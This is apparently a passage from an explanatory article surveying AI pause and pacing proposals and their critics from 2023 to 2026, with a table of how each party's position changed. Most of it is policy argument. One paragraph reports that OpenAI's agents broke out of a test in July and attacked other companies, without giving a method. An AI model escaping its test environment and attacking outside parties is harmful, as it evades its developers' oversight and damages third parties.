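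Amodei still opposes a full stop. He ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, putting a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons first and a "full pacing, or even 'pause'" last, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. In June, Anthropic wanted a way for the world to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By the end of November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. A company can reject a pause now and still want the option later, but governments are less likely to create that option if the companies say it cannot work.

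Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Amodei has the order wrong. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

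In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving defends a pause by a single company, which the 2023 organizers did not ask for. The company would stop its frontier training on terms it defined itself, move staff to safety and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. This needs no treaty, but Irving admits that a promise to resume is hard to manage, because the company would have to judge its rivals' behavior from ambiguous evidence.

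Elon Musk signed the letter, announced xAI in July 2023 and later built the Colossus sites. He answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right," according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. In his post, he set no limit or date and gave no reason of his own.

### Objections that have not changed

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, still rejects any pause. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) repeats the group's argument from about a year and a half earlier that a moratorium would need every government and every computer company to take part, though each would have a strong incentive to defect. The group argues that reliable detection would not solve this, because complying governments could not force a large power to obey, and that a working pause would require "systematic surveillance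 and control" of computing worldwide.

The group also cites its own attempt to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it. This is a good argument against expecting verification technology to produce an agreement by itself, but a weaker one against the hardwired pause, whose supporters assume that both governments already want a pause. The group also fears that describing AI as a danger encourages the US government to treat it as a weapon.

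Supporters have responded to Belrose's 2023 warning about a compute overhang. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on more efficient AI chips, and the hardwired pause would change what factories make. But Belrose also warned that a world authority strong enough to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, and every control that supporters add to deal with the overhang makes that objection harder to dismiss.

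### Positions then and now

| | 2023 | 2025–2026 | Stated reason for change | Link to the buildout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | **Target:** models above GPT-4. **Duration:** at least six months. **Enforcement:** labs, then governments | **Target:** superintelligence and self-improvement. **Duration:** until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents. **Enforcement:** unspecified in the 2025 statement | AI approaching a "runaway" | None stated |
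| PauseAI | **Target:** AI software, without limits on chip development, by Belrose's account | **Target:** superintelligence. **Duration:** temporary, no date. **Enforcement:** international agreement, chip controls | Danger possible by 2027 or 2028 | Large runs are hard to hide |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI | **Target:** large training runs. **Duration:** indefinite. **Enforcement:** worldwide ban, force if necessary | **Target:** superintelligence, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. **Duration:** possibly decades. **Enforcement:** treaty, inspections, force if necessary | Same aim, more detailed rules | Growing numbers of chips are harder to track |
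| Musk | Signed the letter | Supports Amodei's call, without terms of his own | None in his post | None stated |
| Altman | Criticized the letter as vague | **Target:** the speed of progress. **Duration:** open-ended. **Enforcement:** safety cases, auditors, federal rules | Hugging Face attack, new capabilities | None stated |
| Amodei | Did not sign; later said a pause then made little sense | **Target:** the speed of progress. **Duration:** hopes to gain a year or two. **Enforcement:** evaluators, industry limits, law | Self-improving AI, Hugging Face attack | None stated |
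| Internet Governance Project | No pause (early 2025) | No pause | No change | None stated |

Only PauseAI and MIRI connect their proposals to the amount of hardware. PauseAI stresses that a very large training run is easier to notice, while MIRI's Barnett worries about the chips outside the large sites. Hardware affects how they would enforce a ban, but both want one because of the danger of superintelligence.

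The reasons Altman and Amodei give for changing their position fit the timing. Colossus opened in 2024, and construction continued for almost two years before either man called for the industry to slow down. Both did so within about two months of the Hugging Face attack. The buildout may still have contributed, since more compute helped companies train the models that alarmed them. Competition explains more clearly why they stop short of a pause. Amodei worries about authoritarian governments taking the lead, and both men want rules that also apply to their rivals.

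The Future of Life Institute, Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* have also come to share a concern about AI that speeds up its own development. In 2023 the question was whether a model was larger or more powerful than GPT-4. A limit on self-improvement would apply to research a company does with its models, which is much harder for outsiders to see than a large data center.

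### Did events prove the letter wrong?

In April 2026, as Congress considered the data-center moratorium, Koopman and Frazier (2026) argued in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that events had proved the 2023 letter wrong. Both work at the Abundance Institute, which opposes such limits. They counted six periods of six months since the letter, during which labs went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without a pause and "nothing fundamentally broke." They noted that AI had not taken over critical infrastructure or destabilized governments. They also said that nobody had proposed a workable system of governance that a pause would give time to set up. They argued that developers and institutions learn how to control a technology by using it.

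The letter's supporters can answer the first point by citing the letter's wording. The signatories called for an immediate stop because they thought the risks were serious, but they did not predict a catastrophe by a certain date. Three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a moderate risk. Suppose someone gave equal probability to the view that the chance of catastrophe over those three years was 10% and the view that it was zero. After three years without one, they should lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to about 47%. The evidence is strong only against the view that an early disaster was nearly certain.

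In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, which contradicts Koopman and Frazier's description of the models as "constrained by the institutions deploying them." Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, so the incident was not the disaster that Koopman and Frazier said had not happened.

Koopman and Frazier's complaint about governance depends on what counts as "feasible." The Future of Life Institute published recommendations within weeks of its letter, and MIRI's draft treaty and the Compute Pause Button appeared before April 2026. Koopman and Frazier could say that no government would adopt these proposals. But three years of deployment had not produced the necessary tools either, since lab employees wrote in July that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI development.

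Koopman and Frazier have a stronger argument about timing. Amodei also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to teach researchers much, and no government could have verified it. That is a reason to doubt the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it is little reason to doubt a pause now, when more capable models give researchers more to study.

The letter also had political drawbacks. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says that he misjudged the letter at the time and now thinks it weakened the May 2023 statement on extinction. He writes that opponents have since used the letter to mock people who warn about future AI, even though most of those people did not want a pause then and do not want one now.

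### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

Some critics suspect that industry leaders support pacing because it would keep them in the lead. TheWrap reports the concern that Amodei's rules would secure Anthropic's position and hold back smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful labs in one country would decide how fast everyone could advance. He particularly opposes letting them coordinate under an antitrust waiver, according to The Times of Israel. Altman has said that companies can start on safety without such a waiver.

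Amodei's own essay gives the suspicion some support, since he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. China's state-run Global Times made the same accusation on China's behalf, claiming that the plan would restrain the country through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

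There is also evidence that the fear is sincere. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that executives who sound measured in public tell him in private that they are afraid. OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. Support from Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is weaker evidence of sincerity, since a company that is behind can gain when the leaders slow down.

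Rules can also favor the leading companies, whatever those companies' motives. Alek Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments while companies pressed them to approve, and the companies could continue as before "with a stamp of approval." Altman's plan to require safety cases before some training runs partly addresses another of Westover's objections, that checks before release come too late, but it does not specify what a convincing case would look like.
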